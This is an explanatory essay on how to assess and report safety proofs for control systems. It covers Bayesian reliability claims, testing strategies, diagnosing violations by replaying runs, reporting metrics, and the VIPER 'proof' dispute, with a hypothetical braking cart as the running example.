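If a faulty cart would rarely fail, 300 clean runs are almost no evidence that the cart is perfect. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) consider an assessor who gives a 50% probability of perfection and a 1% probability of a failure rate above one in 1,000, but doesn't specify how the other 49% is distributed. In the worst case, all of that 49% is on failure rates too small for any test to reveal. Even 100,000 clean runs then raise the probability of perfection only to 50.5%.

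Zhao and colleagues consider such a distribution unreasonable. When they allowed only smooth, single-peaked distributions for the imperfect case, the lowest value they found after 100,000 clean runs was 0.96. They also reject the opposite extreme, which rules out small failure rates, as the 1% in the cart example does.

An owner may care less about whether a cart is perfect than about whether its next 1,000 runs will be clean. If a faulty cart would fail in 0.01% of runs, the engineer's probability that the cart is perfect rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, but the chance that the next 1,000 runs are all clean is 95%. That chance is also 95% if a faulty cart would fail in 1% of runs, because the test would probably have exposed such a cart, but it is only 73% if a faulty cart would fail in 0.1% of runs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*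 (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the most pessimistic distribution for this kind of prediction. It stresses that an assumption that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

### Where the starting probability comes from

Readers may object that 0.5 is arbitrary. Ideally, the number would come from a track record. Bertolino and Strigini suggest counting how often similar uses of formal proof failed to prevent defects, but wrote in 1998 that nobody was collecting those statistics. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) uses the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. For a program with a lot of unproved code, 0.5 may be optimistic, given the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found around proved protocols.

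Without such data, the number rests on expert judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect such judgement to remain part of safety assessment (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011). *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting distribution. It recommends stating only the beliefs that the evidence supports and then taking the worst case. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving on real roads.

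The objection is a strong reason not to quote 0.95 as a test result, but a weaker reason to reject the method, because the engineer can separate the evidence from the starting opinion. If faulty carts fail in 1% of runs, 300 clean runs multiply the odds that a cart is perfect by about 20, whatever the odds were before. Someone who rejects the starting probability of 0.5 can multiply their own odds by the same factor. A confirmed violation reduces the probability of perfection to zero from any starting point.

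### Can anyone prove a physical system safe?

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove how a program will behave on a real computer. A proof about an algorithm can be conclusive because an algorithm is abstract, but people know how physical objects such as computers behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.

Ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) responded angrily in *Editorial Process Verification*. They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since researchers did not promise an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had made that promise. Hoare had written that pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it.

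Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, took a position between the two. A theorem is about a mathematical model, and people have to observe the machine to find out whether it matches the model. The same is true wherever people apply mathematics to the world, and models of computers are better than most because people design and understand the machines. Much later, Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, pointed out that the literal claim of impossibility has a trivial counterexample. If every program satisfies the specification, the proof takes a single step. But such a specification places no requirements on the program, so the counterexample doesn't address Fetzer's main concern.

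Fetzer (1990) concluded that a purely formal assessment may be enough for a video game but not for radiation therapy, because nobody can know how a system will perform without testing it. This is clearly true of the cart's brakes, since no calculation can establish that they deliver 2 m/s². But tests do not give certainty either. Barwise's position fits both facts, and a probability of perfection below one can express the remaining doubt.

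### Why a violation rate does not carry over to new conditions

If the proof is correct, every violation involves a failed assumption, so for runs,

violation rate = P(an assumption fails) × P(violation, if an assumption fails).

The theorem determines neither factor. The cart designed for slopes of up to 2% hits the wall whenever its filter has to stop it on a 4% slope. If one test run in 100 is on such a slope, the violation rate is 1%. The same cart would have a rate of 33% in a warehouse where a third of the runs are on such slopes, and no violations in a level warehouse.

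Guo and colleagues' results show how much the violation rate can change even when the theorem and the test environment stay the same. Besides the learned planner, they tested a simple planner that drives each agent directly towards its goal, both with and without their proved controller. The table gives the percentage of agents that were unsafe at some point.

| Environment | Simple planner, no safety controller | Simple planner, proved controller | Learned planner, proved controller |
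|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing out goals (LidarSpread) | 67.77 | 2.40 | 0.17 |
| Fixed goals (LidarTarget) | 37.57 | 1.23 | 0.33 |
| Forming a line (LidarLine) | 66.70 | 3.13 | 0.27 |
| Bicycle steering (LidarBicycle) | 39.03 | 2.83 | 1.42 |
| Simple drones (LinearDrone) | 25.57 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Detailed quadrotors (CrazyFlie) | 25.80 | 1.37 | 0.13 |

In LidarSpread, replacing the simple planner with the learned one reduced the share of unsafe agents from 2.40% to 0.17%. The theorem covers the controller in both cases, so the planner must have changed how often the theorem's assumptions failed or how often a failure led to a violation. With the simple planner, agents frequently got stuck, and only 49% reached their goals safely, compared with 87% with the learned planner. The likely reason, though it was not measured, is that stuck agents crowd together. Crowding makes it more likely that three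 constraints reach their limits at once or that a fourth neighbour comes too close.

An engineer who took 0.17% to be a property of the controller and then replaced the planner could therefore get fourteen times as many unsafe agents. The upper bound from a clean test also applies only to the setup and conditions tested. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates failure rates only for a fixed set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 m/s with one software version. It also shows that records without the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For a monitor that triggers the cart's brakes, for example, four recorded errors could be four needless stops or four failures to brake when needed.

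A safety proof for a cart still applies in a new warehouse if the proof's assumptions hold there. An engineer can check the assumption about slopes by measuring them before the cart's first run.

### Random and adversarial tests

To estimate a failure rate, a tester has to choose cases with the same probabilities as in real use and judge each outcome correctly. Littlewood and Rushby consider such random testing feasible for rates down to about one in 10,000. An adversarial tester instead looks for the cases most likely to cause a violation.

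Adversarial testing is much more efficient than random testing at refuting an absolute guarantee, because one violation is enough. If one run in 1,000 has a 4% slope, a random test of 300 runs has a 74% chance of including no such slope. A tester who reads the list of assumptions can try one on the first run.

But the violation rate in an adversarial test can be much higher than the rate in use. Suppose 200 of 400 test runs are on 4% slopes, and those 200 are the only ones that end in the wall. The rate in the test is 50%, but if such slopes make up 0.1% of runs in use, the rate in use is only 0.1%. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run by how common its conditions are in use compared with the test. Here each steep run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 200 × 0.002/400 = 0.1%. The correction works only if the tester knows how often steep slopes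 occur in use.

An adversarial test that finds no violations can also be strong evidence. If each adversarial run has a 50% chance of exposing a faulty cart, ten independent runs without a violation raise the probability that the cart has no faults from 0.5 to 0.999. But the 50% is usually a guess, and the tests cover only the failures that the tester thought of.

Random tests can reveal failures that nobody thought of. Bertolino and Strigini mention the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. A single realistic test would have exposed it. They recommend both looking for faults and measuring failure rates, since each can reveal problems the other misses.

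### A proved system at 1% or an unproved one at 0.5%

Suppose a buyer is choosing between a cart with a safety proof that hit the wall in 1% of test runs and a cart without a proof that hit it in 0.5%. The difference may be due to chance. If each cart made 1,000 runs, one hit the wall 10 times and the other 5 times. Two carts equally likely to hit the wall, with 15 hits between them, would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time. If each cart made 10,000 runs, with 100 hits for one and 50 for the other, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

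If the proved cart really does collide twice as often as the unproved one under the same conditions, the unproved cart looks like the better choice, because the violations show that the proved cart's guarantee does not cover the tested configuration. The choice could still reverse if the proved cart's violations are less severe. A proof may limit how far the cart can overshoot, and overshooting by 2 mm in 1% of runs is better than hitting the wall at full speed in 0.5%.

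The case for the proved cart is that its engineers have a list of assumptions to check after the test, and correcting the one that failed may remove every violation. The engineers of the unproved cart can repair the failures they have seen, but they have no comparable argument that none are left. A cart with a 0.5% chance of a violation per run has only a 0.7% chance of completing 1,000 runs without one. If there is a 90% probability that the repair removed every violation from the proved cart, its chance is at least 90%.

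That 90% needs new evidence. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a failure during final testing refutes the claim of perfection and that the developers must then replace the whole possibly perfect system. Even on a more lenient view, the repaired cart is a new system with a new starting probability. The engineers have just learned that they overlooked something, which is a reason to choose a lower number than before.

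A buyer who has to use one of the carts now, unchanged and in the tested conditions, should therefore prefer the unproved one if its violations are no more severe. The proved cart is better if there is time to find the failed assumption and test the repair, or if the conditions will change in ways that engineers can check against the proof. Sometimes the buyer can combine the two by running the proved filter behind the unproved controller, but the combination would need its own test.

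## Tracing and reporting violations

To repair a cart that was proved safe, engineers first need to find which assumption in the proof failed. They can seldom tell from the violation alone, because a cart that ends up past the wall may have braked late, braked weakly or measured the distance incorrectly. They can usually identify the cause by rerunning the same event and changing one thing at a time.

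### Replaying the run

Before looking for a cause, the engineers should check that the event is real and that it breaks the property in the theorem. That property allows the cart to touch the wall.

The engineers then replay the run with the same starting state, driver commands, random numbers and software version. The replay has to reproduce the violation before they change anything. Otherwise, if the violation later disappears, they can't tell whether their change removed it.

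Zhou and colleagues' original records for their cruise control listed each fallback without its cause, so they reran 540 episodes (270,000 steps) with extra code that recorded why each fallback happened. The code ran after the filter had chosen its action and could not influence the car. Every state and action matched the original run exactly, so the causes they found also apply to the original fallbacks.

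Sometimes a log contains enough data to test the theorem. Under Zhou and colleagues' theorem, a step is safe if the prediction error is within its limit and the applied action meets the constraint in the nominal model. They checked 90,000 recorded steps per method and found no violation on any step where both conditions held. The same check can find the first step where an assumption failed, which may be long before the violation.

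Replays are harder to interpret if the system magnifies tiny differences. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) compared old and new releases of widely used simulators by giving both the same starting state and actions. In thirteen pairs of releases, the two simulations of a double pendulum drifted so far apart that the physics seemed to have changed. But they had differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ on the first step, a rounding difference, and the gap then grew tenfold about every 32 steps.

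In a chaotic system like this, almost any change can make a particular violation disappear, so engineers have to repeat the test many times with and without the change and compare the violation rates. They have to do the same on real hardware, where nobody can replay a run exactly.

### Restoring one assumption at a time

Once the replay works, the engineers make one assumption true, keep everything else the same, and see what happens to the violation. The table lists the main changes for the cart and the pattern to expect from each cause.

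| Suspected cause | Change in the replay | Expected pattern if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slow updates | Halve the update interval but keep the physics step | The largest overshoot halves, but nearly as many runs have a violation |
| Coarse simulation | Shorten the physics step but keep the update interval | The overshoot changes although the controller is the same |
| Solver tolerance | Make the tolerance ten times smaller | The overshoot shrinks to about a tenth |
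| Weak brakes | Remove the actuator limit | The violation disappears; before the change, doubling the speed quadrupled the overshoot |
| Late response | Remove the delay | The violation disappears; before the change, doubling the speed doubled the overshoot, and faster updates did not remove it |
| Steep slope | Level the track | Same as for weak brakes |
| Sensor error | Give the filter the true distance and speed | The violation disappears; a constant distance error causes the same overshoot at every speed |
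| Conflicting constraints | Remove the other constraint | The violation disappears; it had followed steps with slack or a fallback |
| Rounding | Use higher precision | The outcome changes only if the margin was almost zero |
| Error in the code | Substitute a simple, slow program | The violation disappears; the same input had always reproduced it |

Halving the update interval is most useful when the engineers measure the overshoot instead of only checking whether the cart hit the wall. If slow updates are one cause among several, the largest overshoot is roughly

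c + kT

where T is the update interval, kT is the part due to slow updates and c is everything else. Suppose the largest overshoot is 30 cm with an interval of 0.1 s and 20 cm with 0.05 s. Then kT was 20 cm at the longer interval and c is 10 cm, so even an infinitely fast controller would leave the cart 10 cm past the wall. A sensor that reads 10 cm too long would explain the remainder.

A setting may not have the effect its name suggests. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) added faults to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block and move it. One fault was meant to delay the arm's view of the scene by up to 1.5 s, but the simulator had stored only 0.5 s of history, so the actual delay was 0.5 s at every setting. The arm succeeded in all 30 of these runs, and anyone who looked only at the settings would have concluded that it can tolerate a delay of 1.5 s.

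A change can also alter more than one thing. Zhou and colleagues added the exact nominal model to a filter that had used a single, slightly different model, and safe episodes rose from 97 to 140 out of 180. They point out that this also raised the number of models the filter had to satisfy from one to two, so the better model may not account for the whole improvement. In a simulator that draws new random noise at every step, shortening the step also changes the noise.

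Comparing the same starting situations before and after a change helps show which violations are new. When Zhou and colleagues added a margin for prediction errors, safe episodes rose from 1,993 to 2,102 out of 2,400. The change made 110 episodes safe and one unsafe, for a net gain of 109. The newly unsafe episode is worth replaying separately, because a change meant only to add safety produced a violation.

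The simulator's accuracy should be checked first, because numerical errors can hide other errors. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tried to locate wrong physical constants in Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, by checking whether its energy stayed constant. At the standard time step of 0.2 s, the simulator's energy error was so large that they could not locate even a 30% error in a mass. With a time step of 0.05 s, they could locate errors of 0.1%.

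Their method recovers an equation from the recorded motion, then varies one physical constant at a time and checks whether any value explains the equation. In all seven tests with a single wrong constant, it correctly identified which constant was wrong. In seven tests with other faults, such as a missing term in the equations of motion, it reported that no constant fitted rather than selecting the closest fit. With slight noise in the data, however, it identified only two of the seven wrong constants.

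Engineers testing a cart need the same option. If the violation persists after they restore every assumption on the list, the list is incomplete, the code is wrong, or the theorem is false. The last of these happened with a theorem about stochastic barrier functions, which So and colleagues refuted.

### Causes that interact

Correcting one assumption at a time can fail to reveal the cause of a violation when two assumptions are false. Suppose the cart coasts at 2 m/s, its brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s² and its distance sensor reads 10 cm too long. The filter starts braking 0.9 m from the wall, but the cart needs 1.25 m, so it has 35 cm too little room to stop. Correcting only the brakes still leaves it 10 cm too little, and correcting only the sensor leaves it 25 cm too little. An engineer who records only whether the cart hit the wall would see a collision every time and wrongly conclude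 that neither the brakes nor the sensor mattered.

A safety margin can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the same cart's filter starts braking 30 cm earlier. The cart now lacks only 5 cm of stopping distance, and repairing either the brakes or the sensor removes 100% of the violations, so it makes no sense to add the two shares. One convention is to average each fault's effect over every possible order of repair. Here that gives each fault half, because whichever repair comes first removes all the violations.

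To detect interactions between suspected causes, engineers have to test them in combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n causes, so two causes have four and eight have 256. Zhou and colleagues ran all four combinations of two features that adjusted their filter during the drive. With neither feature, 144 of 180 episodes were safe. Adjusting the margin raised this to 161, selecting among the models left it at 144, and using both gave 161. In this test, the margin accounted for the whole improvement, with no sign of an interaction.

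A small number of runs can miss interactions between faults. Joy combined the delayed view with a gripper that sometimes lost its hold, and the arm succeeded in two of five runs, the same as with the slipping gripper alone. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 12% to 77%, so the matching results are only weak evidence that the delay had no additional effect.

Joy's main comparison is more informative because it used matched runs. A language model (Llama 3) and a simple scripted program each planned the arm's movements in 75 runs with the same starting positions and faults. The scripted program succeeded in 64% of runs and the language model in 44%. The outcomes were identical in 60 of the 75 pairs. In the other 15, Joy corrupted the text of the plan, which could not affect the scripted program because it never turned its plan into text. The 20-point difference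 therefore does not reflect how well the language model coped with slipping or delays.

Without such tests, a list of plausible causes does not show how much each contributed. Guo and colleagues name four causes for their violations, three of which would be easy to test. They could halve the time step, let each agent consider all five others on the flat maps instead of the nearest three, or give each agent its neighbours' true states. The fourth cause is that more constraints reach their limits than an agent has controls. They cannot switch this off, but they could count how many violations it preceded.

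### Counting steps, agents, runs and incidents

The same recordings can give very different rates depending on whether events are counted per step or per episode. In Zhou and colleagues' cruise-control study, the fixed-margin filter used its fallback on 1.4% of steps but in 78% of episodes. The per-step rate is more useful for estimating how often the car brakes hard, and the per-episode rate for estimating how many drives include a moment that the theorem doesn't cover.

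Guo and colleagues reported the percentage of agents that were unsafe, which was 1.42% in their least safe environment. Each episode had three agents, so up to 4.3% of episodes could have had a violation if only one agent failed in each. The figure would be 2.1% if every violation was a collision between two agents, and 1.4% if all three agents always failed together. Which of these is closest can't be determined from the published rate.

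A monitor that checks many times a second can also count one event repeatedly. In one of Joy's test conditions, the monitor recorded 124 violations from only two incidents, which together lasted 602 steps, or about 2.5 seconds. Joy treated an incident as over after 15 steps without a violation, and any limit from 1 to 60 steps gave the same number of incidents. This check is worth copying because the number could depend heavily on the limit for a system that moves rapidly in and out of its safe set.

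The measured safety rate depends on how long a run lasts and what happens in it. In a test with 120 drives, Zhou and colleagues' fixed-margin filter kept 97.5% of them safe for the first 100 steps but only 80% for 250 steps, and no more became unsafe by step 500. The car in front first braked at step 80 or 100 (8 or 10 seconds), so the 100-step test ended before most of the danger had developed.

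A violation rate per step can be misleading when crashes end a run. Without a filter, 904 of 2,400 drives in Zhou and colleagues' main comparison ended in a collision. Each crash adds only one unsafe step for the collision itself, while a car that follows slightly too closely for 20 seconds adds 200, so the rate would make the second car look far worse.

It often helps to count a safety filter's demands, the occasions when it had to act. If the driver stops the cart in 990 of 1,000 runs and the filter fails in the other ten, the violation rate is 1% of runs but 100% of demands. The rate per run matters to an owner with the same driver, but the rate per demand shows that the filter doesn't work.

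### How severe a violation is

A count treats a light touch and a crash as equal. For the cart, the most useful measure of severity is the speed at impact. If the cart reaches the wall s metres short of the distance it still needs, and its brakes deliver b, it hits the wall at

√(2bs).

A cart that brakes at b = 2 m/s² hits the wall at 0.89 m/s if it has 20 cm too little room to stop, and at 0.09 m/s if it has 2 mm too little. A cart that brakes at 1.6 m/s² and has 25 cm too little room also hits the wall at 0.89 m/s, so the shortfall s alone is not enough to compare two carts. The impact energy is the cart's mass times b times s. For a 500 kg cart, that is 200 joules in both 0.89 m/s crashes and 2 joules in the 0.09 m/s crash.

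When a violation is not a collision, its depth and duration matter more. A car that follows 10 cm too closely for a second is in much less danger than one that follows 5 m too closely for a minute. In Joy's tests, one fault pushed the arm's target out of reach, and the success rate was 0% at every fault strength. But with the scripted program, the block ended up 18, 22 or 28 cm from its target, depending on how strong the fault was.

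Kushwaha and Biron use the smallest value of h in each run, which shows how deep the violations were and how close the safe runs came to the boundary. But h needs a unit. For a cart that had to stay between −0.2 and 0.2 m, they give a smallest h of about 1.9, even though by their definition h cannot exceed 0.4 m while the cart is within its limits. The figure must be on a different scale, so a reader can't convert it into a distance.

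### What to put in a test report

A report on a proved system should let the reader see what the proof covers, what the test measured and how the two are related. It needs at least:

- the exact theorem, including the safe set and whether it applies at every instant or only at updates
- each assumption, marked as proved, tested or only assumed, and any that the test is known to have broken
- the violation rate with its unit, its threshold and a confidence interval
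- separate rates for slack, fallbacks and solver failures
- the depth and duration of the violations and, for collisions, the speed at impact
- the causes found, the replays that support them and the number of violations still unexplained
- the conditions tested, such as speeds, surfaces, length of runs and software version, and how well the system did its job

Zhou and colleagues give the status of their assumptions in a small table, which makes it easy to see that the proof did not cover every step. The statistical assumptions about the data are listed as "not estimated". A constant in the proof follows from a formula, and they checked in the recorded runs that the filter used the right model and margin. They assumed that every applied action, including the fallback, meets the constraint, and they logged each time one did not.

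The theorem no longer applies when a filter uses slack to relax its constraints, so Kushwaha and Biron argue for reporting how often and by how much it does so, separately from violations. A run with slack and no violation was safe, but the proof didn't guarantee it. If a run has a violation but no slack, fallback or solver failure, the filter found an action that satisfied its constraints as computed, so engineers should first suspect the model, the sensors or the time between updates.

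The same paper shows why a report should include how well the system did its job. With one setting, the filter overrode the two-legged Walker's own controller on 85% of steps, and violations fell from 37% of steps at the standard setting to 6.7%. But the robot had barely learned to walk. Its average reward was about 26, compared with 2,607 at the standard setting, and Kushwaha and Biron call the violation rate misleading. Early in training, all settings looked safe because the robot could not yet move fast enough to break the speed limit.

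In many safety-critical industries, such a report would become part of a safety case, which the British defence standard 00-56 describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, links each claim in a safety case to measurements with thresholds, so a measurement past its threshold shows that the claim is false. The cart's assumption that slopes never exceed 2% can be treated as one of these claims, and measuring the slopes may expose a problem before any cart hits a wall.

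### A model report

The following report on the cart with the simple filter is invented.

> The theorem guarantees that the cart never passes the wall (d ≥ 0) if five assumptions hold. The program must compute h correctly (proved), the brakes must deliver 2 m/s² (tested in 200 real stops), the sensors must be exact (assumed), the floor must be level (assumed), and the filter must act continuously (false, because it updates every 0.05 s). In 1,000 independent simulated runs of software version 3, with the cart coasting at up to 2 m/s, the filter had to stop the cart in 14 runs, and 12 runs overshot by more than 1 cm (1.2%; 95% interval 0.6% to 2.1%). The median overshoot was 5 cm, the largest was 9 cm, and the highest impact speed was 0.6 m/s. Lost sensor readings triggered the fallback in 4 runs (0.4%), all of them safe. The filter has no solver and no slack. The cause of the violations was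 the slow update rate, since none of the 12 runs overshot by more than 2 mm when replayed with 1,000 updates a second. Nobody has tested the faster filter in new runs.

The line about demands shows that the filter failed in 12 of the 14 runs in which it had to stop the cart. A buyer who saw only the 1.2% might think that the filter nearly always works. The filter is still worth repairing, because the overshoots are small and the cause is clear.

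### The VIPER microprocessor

A careful report is of little use if the advertising doesn't match it. The best-known dispute about this concerned VIPER, a microprocessor that researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed in the 1980s for uses in which a failure could kill people. Testing can never cover everything a microprocessor might do, as MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines*, so the developers wanted a mathematical specification of VIPER's behaviour and a formal proof that the detailed design met it. Many people greeted the chip as a triumph for British computer science.

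Kershaw wrote in *Dependable systems using 'VIPER'* (1989) that a "complete chain of proof" connected the VIPER chip's specification to its designs at the level of gates, the basic logic circuits. But Avra Cohn, the Cambridge researcher who had done much of the proof, had verified a major part of the design but not down to the gates, and the specification left out some important operating modes, according to a memoir of a Cambridge colleague, *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994), 28 February 1948 -- 22 August 2017* (2018).

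Marketing material exaggerated the work on VIPER so much that Cohn wrote *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* to discuss what such a proof can and cannot establish. The paper credits the designers with planning a formal verification from the start. The memoir adds that no formal proof can cover the designer's intentions or the physical chip.

The claims led to legal disputes. *User Threatens Court Action over MoD Chip* (1990) reported that VIPER's first commercial user, the Australian company Teknis, was threatening to sue for alleged misrepresentation. Teknis was using the chip in a control system for railway signals and level crossings, and wanted assurances that VIPER could do what the ministry and its partners claimed. It was also threatening action against Charter Technologies, a commercial licensee. Charter itself sued the ministry but went into liquidation before the case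 came to trial, so no court ruled on what "proof" meant in the claims about VIPER.

In May 1991, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of the British Parliament, the MP Tam Dalyell asked whether the ministry would accept full responsibility for any injury or death caused by VIPER design errors in the ministry's own safety-critical systems. In June, he asked about the ministry's dealings with Charter and its announcements on the chip's reliability. The minister answered that there was "nothing to add at this stage" (Hansard, 1991).

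The dispute mixed up two problems. The claim of a complete chain of proof was false even by mathematical standards, because part of the chain was missing. Completing the proof would have fixed that, but a railway engineer could still have mistaken it for a guarantee about the physical chip. Listing the assumptions helps prevent that mistake, but someone still has to check the proof to find missing parts.

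*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a paper on a verified chip design, handles both problems better. It identifies which links in its verification chain rely only on a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. It also states that the chip has not yet been built and that none of its results depend on physical measurements.

### Should anyone write "provably safe"?

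Terms such as "provably safe" and "guaranteed" are worth keeping mainly because they express a real difference. When a filter has a theorem, an engineer can check the theorem's conditions in a new warehouse, which isn't possible with a filter that someone tuned until the crashes stopped. Researchers in control theory also know that every theorem has assumptions. If they had to avoid the word "guarantee", they would need another word for the same thing, and advertisers would soon misuse that word too.

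The case for dropping the terms is that people repeat them without their assumptions. Guo and colleagues list "formal safety guarantees at every timestep during both training and execution" among their contributions, but their theorem covers continuous time, not the simulator's discrete steps. Anyone who repeats that phrase on its own promises that there will be no violations, although the same list also mentions "almost perfect safety rates".

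Joseph Goguen's textbook *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) suggests a much weaker claim. It argues that the most anyone can truthfully say about a "verified chip" is that certain kinds of design errors have become far less likely. It adds that knowingly making misleading claims about the reliability of a critical system should arguably be a crime. The weaker claim is hard to misuse, but it leaves out information the cart's buyer would want, such as which errors the proof excludes and how strong the brakes have to be.

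It is better to say "proved" about a theorem than to describe a machine as "provably safe". For the invented cart, one could write: "We proved that the filter keeps the cart from passing the wall if the filter acts continuously and the brakes deliver 2 m/s². In tests with 20 updates a second, the cart overshot by more than 1 cm in 1.2% of runs." This is longer than "provably safe" but short enough for an abstract or a brochure, and a buyer who reads nothing else will know that the tested cart did not meet the theorem's conditions.
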